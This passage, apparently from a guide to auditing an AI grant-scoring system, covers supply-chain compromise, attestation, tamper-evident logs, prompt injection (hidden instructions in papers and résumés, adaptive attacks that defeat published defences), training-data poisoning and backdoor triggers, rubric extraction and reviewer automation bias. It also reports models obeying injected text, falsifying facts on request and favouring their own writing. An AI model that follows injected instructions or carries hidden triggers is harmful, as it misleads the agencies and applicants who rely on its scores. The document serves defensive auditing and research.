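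The response could also have gone more smoothly. Staff had the release frozen on PyPI by 13:23 UTC, but it was early morning in California, and the poisoned container images stayed up for nearly another hour while colleagues tried to wake the people with access to that registry. A practice run at that hour would probably have exposed the problem.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz estimated there were about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote.

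The two attacks make it possible to compare the checks open to a customer.

| Check by the agency | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes, not updated that day | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
| Three-day cooldown | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
| Confirming that the release came through the official process | Exposes the malware, if the agency knows what a normal release looks like | Fails, because the official process built the malware |
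| Comparing the package with the public source code | Exposes the malware | Exposes the malware |

The last check takes the most work, and few customers would do it for every package. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, did it for the October release. A line added to a build file made the packaging tool include a folder named "cook", and neither the line nor the folder was in any public version of the source code.

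### Model files and the AI bill of materials

The auditor's simplest check on a model is to compare the hashes of its files with the ones the developer published. A match means that nobody altered the files on the way, but it doesn't show what the developer put in them. The file format also matters, because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. Safer formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and labels.

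An AI bill of materials extends the dependency list to models and their training data. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The first version had ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. When the team tried to use it on the laboratory's own language-model platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, many questions required facts that the developers had never published or that nobody could verify. The team also concluded that a list of components cannot show how they combine to create a weakness.

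Their replacement, the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, asks for test results wherever it can. It has 41 fields in five categories:

| Category | Fields | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 10 | Version, licence, a hash for every file |
| Packaging and file-format safety | 10 | A scan for formats that can run code, a record of blocked files |
| Structure and adapters | 8 | Hashes of adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), checks for altered weights |
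| Runtime probes | 8 | Tests for hidden triggers, leaked personal data and jailbreaks |
| Evaluation and disclosure | 5 | Benchmark results, the cut-off date of the training data |

Only 8 of the 41 fields are mandatory, and all 8 concern the model's identity or packaging. Every test of the model's behaviour, including the search for backdoors, is optional.

Nathanson and colleagues tried the framework on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The file checks worked. The loader refused a file in an unsafe format and a model file in which the team had changed a single byte.

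The contamination probe, which looks for signs that particular text was in the training data, did much worse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.646 on contaminated material and 0.512 on the control, with only 30 items. The team recommends using such probes to decide what to examine more closely, not to accept or reject a model.

AIRS covers text-only language models as files. It leaves out tools, connectors to other software, AI agents, and most of the circumstances in which an organisation runs the model. It also leaves out retrieval stores, the collections of documents from which a system fetches passages for the model to read. Nathanson and colleagues accept that these omissions understate the risk of the whole system.

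AIRS omits a lot that matters to the grant agency. An insider could edit the eligibility rules in the retrieval store so that the model marks down a whole class of applicants, and every AIRS field would stay the same. An AIRS scan would also not have detected the poisoned LiteLLM package, because LiteLLM is connecting software and not part of any model. An agency that receives an AIRS report still needs dependency checks and a test of the retrieval store.

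### Logs that reveal changes

When an applicant appeals, the agency's logs are the main evidence of what happened. The auditor asks who can write to or delete from them, then alters an entry on a test copy to see whether the change is detected.

Bicakci recommends an append-only log built on a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry changes that final hash. The protection depends on somebody outside the agency keeping copies of earlier final hashes, because an insider with full control could otherwise alter an entry and recalculate the whole tree undetected.

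Such a log can show that nobody removed an entry, but not that staff recorded every event. Because language models often give slightly different answers to the same input, a dishonest official could run a friend's application five times and log only the best result. That entry would be genuine. The auditor should compare the number of logged evaluations with an independent count, such as the hosting company's record of computing time.

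### How remote attestation works

In Bicakci's design, remote attestation involves five steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the processor takes a measurement. It hashes the software that runs the model, the model's weights, the rubric and prompt template, and the security settings, and chains these hashes into one value, *M*.
2. The verifier supplies a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
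3. The processor signs the measurement, the nonce and the time together. In Bicakci's notation the report is Sign(*M* ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp), where ‖ means "joined to". The signing key never leaves the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for it.
4. The verifier checks the signature, looks for its own nonce, and compares *M* with the agency's manifest of approved software. The nonce shows that the report is fresh. Without it, the agency could switch models and present yesterday's report.
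5. For each application, software inside the enclave hashes the complete input and the complete output. It signs both hashes, together with the measurement and the output itself, using a key that it created for that session and that the processor's report certifies.

Suppose the agency's record gives an application 62 points out of 100, and the applicant appeals. The auditor finds that the measurement matches the manifest, the signature is valid, and the hash of the output matches the record. If an official had changed the score from 71 to 62 after the model returned it, the hash check would have failed. The auditor can conclude that the approved model, given this input, returned 62.

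Now suppose the model mistook thousands of pounds in the budget for millions and deducted nine points for extravagance. Every check gives the same result as before, because none of them compares the 62 with the score the application deserved. Only someone who reads the application can find the mistake.

The evidence also has two technical limits. The measurement *M* describes the software only as it was at startup, so it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program. The input hash covers both the application and the secret rubric, so an applicant can't recalculate it. They have to trust that the enclave's software hashed the right text, or ask an auditor who is allowed to see the rubric to check.

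### Trust in chip makers and in the manifest

With attestation, the verifier has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the hosting company. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could produce a valid report for software that never ran. The verifier also relies on the chip's built-in software to isolate the enclave, and on whichever service checks the reports. Bicakci warns that a state with detailed knowledge of the chips might be able to forge reports, and suggests using chips from several makers for high-stakes decisions. This helps if the verifier requires matching results from two makers' chips. If it accepts a report from either chip, adding a second maker gives an attacker another way to forge one.

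The manifest needs as much scrutiny as the hardware, because a matching measurement means only that the software is on the manifest. If the manifest still includes a version with a flaw that became public last month, the agency can run that version and pass the check.

The approved list can also be wrong from the start, for example if it includes a slanted rubric or a backdoored model. If the agency had assembled its enclave software on 24 March with the newest LiteLLM, the malware in that release would have become part of the approved software. Before relying on any report, the auditor has to find out how each item got onto the list, who checked it, and whether they compared it with its source.

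## Testing the model against manipulated inputs and training data

Hashes and signatures can confirm that the approved model produced a score and that nobody changed the score afterwards, but they don't show how the model responds to an application written to mislead it. To find out, an auditor has to write such applications, submit them to a test copy of the system, and compare their scores with those of honest versions.

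### How an applicant can instruct the assessor

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a grant application might include an order to award it full marks. A human reviewer would ignore the order and probably report the applicant, but a language model scoring the applications may follow it, because the agency's instructions and the applicant's text reach the model as a single input.

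*Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) describes the discovery in June 2025 of hidden instructions in several academic papers posted online, asking any language model reading the paper for a positive review. In one case, the instructions were in white text at the end. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now classifies such instructions as research misconduct, as *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports. Some authors may instead want to expose reviewers who break the rules by giving the paper to a chatbot. An applicant to an agency that openly uses a model would find it harder to claim that motive.

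White text is easy to remove, but Li and colleagues hid an instruction in a way that is harder to spot. They altered a font so that the character codes in the file spell the instruction while the shapes on the page spell a harmless copyright notice. Bicakci's intake software removes text only from common hiding places, so it would probably miss this. An auditor can test for it by running character recognition on an image of each page and comparing the result with the text extracted from the file. That comparison won't catch an instruction written in visible text, such as in an appendix that no panel member reads.

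### What a sound test has to specify

The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The figure means little unless the auditor also states the goal, the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the result without an attack, and the rule for counting a success.

A realistic goal for an applicant is to lift a proposal from below the funding line to above it. Some published tests use goals that a program can check more easily, such as making the model print a set phrase. A model may print the phrase without changing the proposal's score, or omit it and still accept a false claim about the budget.

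*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. The strongest attacker can see everything inside the model and calculate how a change in the input would affect the output. The next can send any input and see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. The weakest can also send any input but sees only the final text. An applicant may have even less access if they can make only one submission a year and receive a score report months later. But if the agency uses a model that anyone can download, the applicant has nearly as much access as the strongest attacker. The auditor should have at least as much access as the strongest attacker in the threat model, because an audit lasts weeks and attackers can take years.

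The number of attempts can change the reported success rate. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of working. A tester who makes one attempt per application will report a success rate of about 1%. A tester who makes 64 attempts per application, and counts the application as a success if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%.

A test also needs a baseline, which is how often the attacker's goal comes about without an attack. Collu and colleagues took two papers that ICLR had rejected, added a hidden instruction of the kind found in the online papers, and had GPT-4o review each one five times. The average scores were 8.7 and 8.0 out of 10 with the instruction, and 8.3 and 8.0 without it. The instruction therefore had little or no effect, but without the baseline the high scores would have looked like a successful attack. An auditor should also score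 some clean applications twice to see how much the scores vary on their own.

What counts as a successful attack should depend on the attacker's goal. In Li and colleagues' study, a hidden instruction raised GPT-5.4-mini's score for 22% of the weaker papers from one conference, but raised none to 8 out of 10, which the study treats as acceptance. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses three grades of success for attacks on web-browsing AI agents, based on whether the agent opens the attacker's page, interacts with it, or completes the harmful action. For a grant system, the equivalent grades might be a higher score, a score above the funding line, and an award. Measuring the last would require a human panel.

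### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The easiest test is to run a published list of attack texts against the system. These fixed attacks are useful for checking that a known problem has gone away, but the people who wrote them had not seen the defence being tested. An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to what the defence does.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. Some of these protect against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get forbidden output. Every attack repeated the same cycle of proposing some texts, scoring how close each came to the goal, and using the best ones to write more. The team ran the cycle in four ways:

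- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internals which changes to the text would bring the goal closer. The team found current versions unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress towards the goal.
- Search methods have a language model write variations on the most promising texts so far.
- Human attackers work by trial and error. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

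Two of the defences only change the prompt, which would appeal to an agency with a small budget. Spotlighting marks the untrusted document so that the model can recognise it as data, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the trusted request after that document. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, had success rates as low as 1%. The adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both defences.

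More elaborate defences did little better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. The search also got past the four detectors tested, which are separate models that screen text for attacks and that a policy gateway might use. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

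The attacker's knowledge of the defence also mattered. A defence called MELON runs the system a second time with a dummy request and raises an alarm if the system takes the same actions. The search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about this second run, and in 95% when it had a full description. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend telling human testers how the defences work.

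### Adaptive tests in 2026

Models and attackers have both improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team then built an automated attacker from 16 AI agents, which work in eight pairs and share notes and a leaderboard of their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model take one specific action unrelated to the user's request.

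The results for a single target, Gemini 4 Argon, depended heavily on the attacker:

| Model running the attack | Queries allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |

An auditor could truthfully report any of these three figures. The team had switched off the protective software that normally surrounds the Gemini models, so a deployed system may resist manipulation better.

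Experience from earlier cases also helped the attacker. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a weaker model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded within 150 queries in 65% of cases if it started each case without stored strategies. When it could reuse what had worked in earlier cases, it succeeded in 95%. A consultant with many clients could build up a similar store of strategies.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models acting as browser agents on 1,024 tasks each, starting mostly from injections found on live websites. In their original form, the injections succeeded in 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. After up to 64 attempts, with revisions based on the agent's responses, they succeeded in 30.66 to 95.41%.

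Claude Sonnet 5 performed best. Attacks that only had to change its answer succeeded 41% of the time, and attacks that had to make it change something else, such as a file, succeeded 8% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. The higher rate for each model is the better guide for a grant agency, because an applicant who wants a better score only needs to change the model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues gave attackers ten rounds of revision and full knowledge of how each defence worked, though not of its internals. Across 21 combinations of defence and agent type, the attackers reached their final goal about 92% of the time on average. Some successful attacks also worked on other agents without changes. An applicant who doesn't know which model the agency uses could therefore benefit from practising an attack on a different one.

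The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on one small model and found average success rates of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one, with success rates of 2.6% and 4.2% respectively. The defence tested, Progent, sits outside the model and limits what an agent may do. The result is encouraging for AI agents, although it rests on one hand-written adaptive attack. It is less reassuring for a grant agency, because giving scores is the model's permitted task and a rule that blocks forbidden actions can't detect an undeserved 9.

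A failed attack can also mean that the attack was too weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a new defence, describes an automated attack that made no measurable progress against most of the setups tested, so it had nothing to improve on. The paper does not treat this as evidence for the defence, since "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". An auditor can check for this problem by first running the attack on an undefended copy of the system. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended system is not evidence that the defence works.

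### Tests on systems that assess documents

Most of these experiments concern AI agents that browse or use tools. Four studies from 2026 examine tasks more like grant scoring.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models as reviewers of 898 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once clean and once with a single hidden instruction at the start. With the instruction added, GPT-4o-mini gave a score of at least 8 to 67% of the papers it had scored below 8 when clean. The share was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, only 1.8% for GPT-5.4, and between 63% and 71% for the three Gemini models, depending on the conference and year.

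Moving the instruction from the start of the paper to the end raised the share of papers that Gemini 3 Flash promoted from about 70% to 87% on one set, and changing the wording had an even larger effect. The team did not test adaptive attacks, so GPT-5.4's low figure shows resistance to one plain instruction and may not hold against an attacker who keeps trying.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers paper review and résumé screening, among other tasks. Its most effective fixed attack was a message written to look as if it came from someone in authority, such as the hiring manager. GPT-4.1 shortlisted 5% of candidates when their résumés were clean and 98% when the résumés contained such a message. A newer model, GPT-5.6, produced the result the attacker intended 61% of the time on average across four tasks, compared with 8% without an attack.

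Defences that stop attacks in short inputs can fail on long documents. The smaller version of MetaSecAlign let through at most 1% of attacks on three benchmarks with short inputs, but 78% on Liu and colleagues' long documents. The added length seems to weaken the defence, though the study didn't establish how. Grant applications are long, so an agency shouldn't rely on a supplier's figures from short test inputs.

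Agencies may prefer to screen applications with a detector, but detectors can wrongly flag honest applications. In Chen and colleagues' tests on web pages, the best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages. At that rate, an agency with 5,000 honest applications would accuse about 700 applicants of cheating. A small detector trained for the task wrongly flagged only 1.35 to 7.40% of clean pages. On Liu and colleagues' long papers, one detector flagged every clean paper and another missed every attack.

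A model that can detect an attack will not necessarily resist it. Chen and colleagues examined cases in which a model had followed an injected instruction during a task. In 74% of them, the same model identified the page as an attack when asked separately. An auditor who only asks the model whether a document contains an injection is therefore not testing whether the model would follow it.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, studied models that turn suppliers' documents into compliance records, such as hazard summaries, customs classifications and procurement data. They tested five models on six tasks, and 1,953 of 3,000 attacks succeeded, or 65.1%. The average hides very large differences between models:

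| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| An Anthropic Sonnet model | 10.7% |

The last model appears as Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the paper's list of models but as Claude Sonnet 5 in its results, so a buyer can't tell which version produced the good figure.

The attacker's goal mattered almost as much. The Anthropic model never followed a direct order to override its instructions, but it replaced true information with false in 45% of the attacks that asked for this, and GPT-4o did so in all of them. Watson and colleagues suggest that the models complied because a request to correct a fact looks like ordinary work. This is probably the study's most worrying result for a procurement office, because a supplier who wants to look compliant would choose this goal.

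Half of the attacks were also more powerful than a supplier's would be, because the instruction was added to the end of the prompt itself, where a supplier normally can't write. Of these attacks, 73.2% succeeded, compared with 57.0% when the instruction was hidden inside the source document.

Wu and Lim (2026) report a very different result in *Decision Hijacking*. They tested Jev, a model that can only choose from a list of options supplied by the user and report a probability for each. In 510 cases adapted from an existing benchmark, the original attacks led Jev to choose the attacker's option 1.8% of the time. Wu and Lim then revised each attack up to 24 times, guided by the reported probabilities, and the rate rose to 3.5%. They counted a success only if Jev chose the attacker's option in at least three of five fresh runs.

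Wu and Lim's low rate doesn't establish that an agency should restrict its model to fixed choices. They didn't run the same cases on a model that writes text, so the restriction may not be the reason for the low rate. Li and colleagues' reviewers also had to pick their ratings from a fixed scale, and several changed them readily. The adaptive attack on Jev was also mild, since it chose among 72 preset combinations of phrasing and repetition.

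The details of the Jev study are less reassuring for a grant agency than the headline, because an applicant writes most of what a grant-scoring model reads. When the attacker's text made up most of what Jev read, 5 of 30 attacks succeeded (17%). When it sat inside a larger document, 13 of 480 succeeded (2.7%).

### Why these rates cannot be compared

The studies each measured something different, so the 3.5% for Jev and the 34% for Gemini 4 Argon do not mean that Jev is ten times safer.

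| Study | What the attacker wants | Attempts per case | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A high rating for a paper | 1 | A rating that was below 8 reaches at least 8 |
| Watson and colleagues | A changed compliance record | 1 | A program finds a known sign of the attack in the output |
| Wu and Lim | A wrong choice from a list | Up to 25 | At least 3 of 5 fresh runs choose the attacker's option |
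| Chen and colleagues | A wrong answer or action by a browser agent | Up to 64 | One run reaches the goal |
| Kurakin and colleagues | An unrelated action | Up to 320 | One run produces the exact action |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison valid. Comparing a rate after one attempt with a rate after 320 attempts is the same mistake.

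The second condition fails if the judge is unreliable. A program that searches for a telltale phrase will miss a successful attack if the model's response is worded differently, and it may count an attack as successful when the model quotes the phrase to warn the user about it.

Even figures from the same study can mislead. Li and colleagues' percentages cover only papers that each model scored below 8 before manipulation, so the set differs between models. Llama-3.3-70B gave such high scores that only about 8 of the roughly 300 ICLR 2025 papers qualified, which means its 37.5% for that conference represents three papers. For GPT-5.4-mini, every paper qualified. Watson and colleagues' 65.1% depends on the choice of models, and would be about 33% without the three small ones.

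A grant agency choosing between two models should test both on the same applications, with the same attack goal, definition of success, and number of attempts. It should adapt the attacks to each model separately, because reusing attacks developed against the first model would give the second an unfair advantage.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also put text into the model's training data long before anyone submits an application. Such poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase, without the model provider's knowledge. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase in a methods section.

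In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays almost the same as the training dataset grows. They trained models of several sizes on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so the share of it that had to be poisoned was roughly 40 times lower. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

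Fine-tuning is the more immediate concern for an agency that trains a model on its own past decisions. An employee who prepares the training records could add a few dozen invented applications that contain the trigger and carry high scores. The auditor should trace where the records came from, match them to real applications, and look for phrases that are far more common in high-scoring records than in others. A stronger test is to plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the data, retrain the model, and see whether the agency's checks find the trigger.

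Sending test applications to the finished model is a poor way to find a trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a tester who tried a thousand every second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. Ordinary test applications would almost certainly not contain the right phrase, so the model would pass. An auditor with access to the model's weights can look for suspicious patterns inside it, but a clean result would not rule out a trigger. Nasr and colleagues note that stronger attacks have regularly broken published defences against backdoors.

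### Poisoned reference data

The store of reference passages is an easier target than the training data because a false eligibility rule placed there can change scores the same day, without retraining. The false rule does not have to look like an instruction, so a detector that searches for injected commands may miss it.

To test this, the auditor adds a false passage to a copy of the store and runs a set of applications with and without it. The auditor should measure how often the system fetches the passage, how many scores change, and whether anyone notices. The auditor should also compare the live store with its approved sources and check who edited it. A tester who can only submit applications sees a low score but cannot tell that the model relied on a false rule.

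### Extracting a confidential rubric

Watson and colleagues tested attacks meant to make a model leak information it should have left out. These attacks succeeded in 2% of trials with the Anthropic model and 40% with GPT-4o. An applicant who tries to get the rubric copied into the written justification has much the same goal.

An auditor can test for leaks by adding a few unique, meaningless words to the rubric on a test system, submitting hostile applications, and searching the justifications for those words. This search finds only exact copying, so someone who knows the real rubric also needs to read the justifications for paraphrased leaks, such as a statement that international partners are worth ten points.

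An applicant might also work out the rubric from scores alone. If the agency lets applicants preview their score before a deadline, they can submit two versions that differ only in the number of partners and see how the score changes. The auditor can try this with a fixed number of previews and compare the reconstructed rubric with the real one. Applicants who learn the rubric can tailor honest text to it, and no injection test would detect that they had done so.

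### The access each test needs

Suppliers often prefer to give auditors the same access customers have, because this protects their model and takes little effort. Query-only testing is enough to find many prompt injections, but it leaves much else untested.

| Test | Access the auditor needs | What query-only testing can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Many submissions to a test copy, with scores, justifications and details of the defences | Attacks that depend on knowing the cleaning rules or the detector |
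| Poisoned training data | The training records and their origins, and ideally the means to retrain | Almost any poisoning whose effect ordinary applications don't reveal |
| Hidden triggers | The model's weights and training history | Any trigger that the tester doesn't guess |
| Poisoned reference data | The stored passages, their edit history and a log of which ones the model read | A believable score based on a false passage |
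| Rubric extraction | The real rubric, for comparison with the outputs | Leaks that the tester doesn't recognise |

More access helps auditors even when they test for prompt injection. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker read the target model's reasoning as well as its answers, the success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 27% to 39%. An agency that runs a downloaded model can give its auditor all of this. An agency that rents a model from a provider can usually offer the rubric, the reference store and its own fine-tuning data, but not the provider's original training data or weights. Its audit must therefore list poisoning and hidden triggers in the provider's model as exclusions, even if every test application received a sensible score.

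## Threats and failures that security audits often leave out

An agency's lack of authority over a rented model is one of several reasons an audit may leave something out. Some tests are too expensive or illegal. For example, an auditor would have to offer an official a bribe to find out whether the official would take it. Some threats have no accepted method of assessment, so an auditor who looked into them would have no standard to report against. Many harms never come up because the people writing the threat model don't think of them as security problems. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* lists over-reliance on wrong outputs and the reinforcement of bias among the risks that traditional threat models often overlook.

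An agency needs to know why an audit left something out, because the remedy depends on the reason. The agency can renegotiate a contract to gain authority it lacked, or pay for a test that was skipped because it was expensive, but neither will help with a harm that nobody listed.

### An owner who changes the rubric

Most security controls stop people from doing things they lack permission to do, so they do little to constrain the head of a grant programme, who has permission to change the rubric.

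Suppose the head wants more money to go to a particular university. After the applications arrive, she notices that nearly all of that university's proposals include an industrial partner. She changes the rubric to give five points for having one, offers a respectable reason and gets a colleague to approve the change. The model then scores every application against the new rubric. Nobody has broken into the system, and every log entry is true. As Bicakci acknowledges, attestation would prove only that the model applied the flawed rubric consistently.

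Auditors tend to miss this because the owner often commissions the audit and supplies the criteria. They check whether each rubric change was approved, and this one was. Agencies also often change their priorities for good reasons, and a security firm is not especially qualified to judge whether industrial partners should be worth five points.

The auditor can still examine when the rubric changed and what effect the change had. In Bicakci's design, the agency keeps its signed manifest in a public log, so each new version of the rubric has a date. If the agency changed the rubric before the call opened, every applicant could respond to the new version. If the agency changed it after the deadline, at the request of someone who had read the applications, the auditor should ask for the correspondence.

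The auditor measures the effect by scoring the whole round with both the old rubric and the new one. Suppose the change lifts 12 proposals above the funding line, and 9 of them come from a university that submitted a tenth of the applications. In proportion to its applications, that university would have about one. The agency's board then has a specific question to put to the head of the programme, though the pattern doesn't prove a bad motive, since an honest policy of rewarding industrial partners would also help a university that has many of them.

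Other insiders can misuse smaller permissions. An official who assigns proposals to review panels can send a friend's application to the most lenient panel, and the log will again show routine work. The auditor can compare these assignments with declared interests and with what random allocation would have produced. Reading staff members' private messages would reveal more but would be unlawful in many places.

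### Applicants who tailor truthful text

An applicant can also raise a score without lying or hiding anything, by writing in a style the model rates highly. Bicakci cites a study by Sandström and Thelwall, who had language models score the proposals in a classic peer-review dataset and found biases linked to a proposal's framing, length and signs of the applicant's institution.

The easiest way to find the right style may be to have the same model write the text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI became common. They had several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each résumé and then judge the versions. Most models favoured their own text over the human original, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

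Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. For example, a candidate with a 20% chance using a human-written résumé would have about a 25 to 32% chance using the employer's model.

An applicant may not need to guess which model the agency uses. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference between its own text and that of other models, so if it were the assessor, text from another model might do about as well as its own. DeepSeek-V3, however, strongly preferred its own writing to that of Llama 3.3-70B.

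These numbers will not carry over directly to grants, because the models are old and a résumé is far shorter than a research proposal. Quality is also hard to control for, so part of the advantage may have gone to résumés that really were clearer. The result still gives an agency good reason to test its own model, especially because researchers can easily use the same popular models to write applications.

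Security audits leave out applicants' use of chatbots to game funding decisions because nobody has an accepted method for distinguishing gaming from good writing. A detector for hidden instructions won't catch it because the text contains none, and the funding rules may allow AI help with writing. A fairness audit may also miss it, since such audits usually compare groups defined by race, sex or another protected characteristic, not by which chatbot people use.

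A paired test would show whether the agency is rewarding a writing style. The auditor takes, say, 200 past applications, uses a few popular language models to rewrite them without adding facts, and has a person confirm that the content is the same. The agency's model scores both versions, and human reviewers compare them without knowing which is which. If the model scores the rewritten versions six points higher and the reviewers see no difference, the agency is rewarding a style.

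The agency can then try the two remedies that Xu and colleagues tested. One instructs the model to ignore who or what wrote the text and judge only the substance. The other combines the model's vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing. Across the models tested, the remedies reduced the preference for their own writing over human writing by between 17% and 63%, so even the best result left more than a third of it in place.

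### A model that changes during the funding round

A provider can replace the model behind a service without changing the name customers use for it. It can also change the model's hidden instructions or the filters around it. If the agency scores half its applications on Monday and the rest on Wednesday, the provider might update the model on Tuesday to a version that gives scores two points higher. The applicants scored on Wednesday would then have an advantage unrelated to their research.

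The agency usually has no authority over the provider's release schedule, and an auditor can test only the version running at the time. Attestation helps where the provider supports it. Bicakci points to a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected enclave and publishes which versions of the model, the surrounding software and the system prompt it has approved. A customer can see that something changed, but not how the change affected the scores. Without attestation, the agency has to infer changes from the scores.

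Detecting a small shift in scores requires a reference set, a fixed group of past applications that are scored again every day of the round. Suppose the set has 100 applications, and the difference between two scores for the same application has a standard deviation of 4 points when nothing has changed. The average difference across the set then has a standard error of 4/√100, or 0.4 points. A shift of two points would be five standard errors, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

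The agency should also look at each field separately, because an average can hide a change that helps chemists and hurts historians. This requires a larger set of applications. With only 10 in a field, the standard error is 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, so a two-point shift would be easy to dismiss as noise.

The contract can prevent much of the trouble by specifying a model version and forbidding changes during a round. If the model changes anyway, the fairest response is to rescore every application with one version. The agency would also need to repeat its prompt injection tests.

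### Reviewers who accept bad advice

An agency worried about manipulated scores can point to its panel, which makes the final decision. The panel is a security control, and an auditor who relies on it should test it like any other control.

There is good reason to doubt that human oversight works by default. People tend to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

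A controlled experiment from 2025 shows how strong the effect can be. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates in 1,526 hiring scenarios across 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves to control which racial group the recommendations favoured, and by how much.

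Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or when the recommendations were even-handed. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. They followed the recommendations closely whether these matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Previous experience of hiring or AI seemed to make no difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

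The experiment probably overstates the risk for a grant panel. Wilson and colleagues matched the candidates' work histories for quality, so participants gave up little by taking the advice, and they had only four minutes. A panel member who has spent an hour on a proposal has better grounds for disagreeing with a score.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions in which some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. On those questions, among people who saw only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay participants were wrong 75.5% of the time. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes. When the suggestions came with written reasoning but no highlighted text, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the lay group. This matters for Bicakci's design, which shows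 every panel member a written justification.

The European Commission ran a similar experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The participants often rejected advice, but they did not reject discriminatory advice more often than fair advice, as a human check is meant to do. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

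Auditors leave reviewers out of audits partly because an honest person's misjudgement doesn't look like a security failure. Testing reviewers properly also takes up experts' time and involves showing them false information, which may need their consent.

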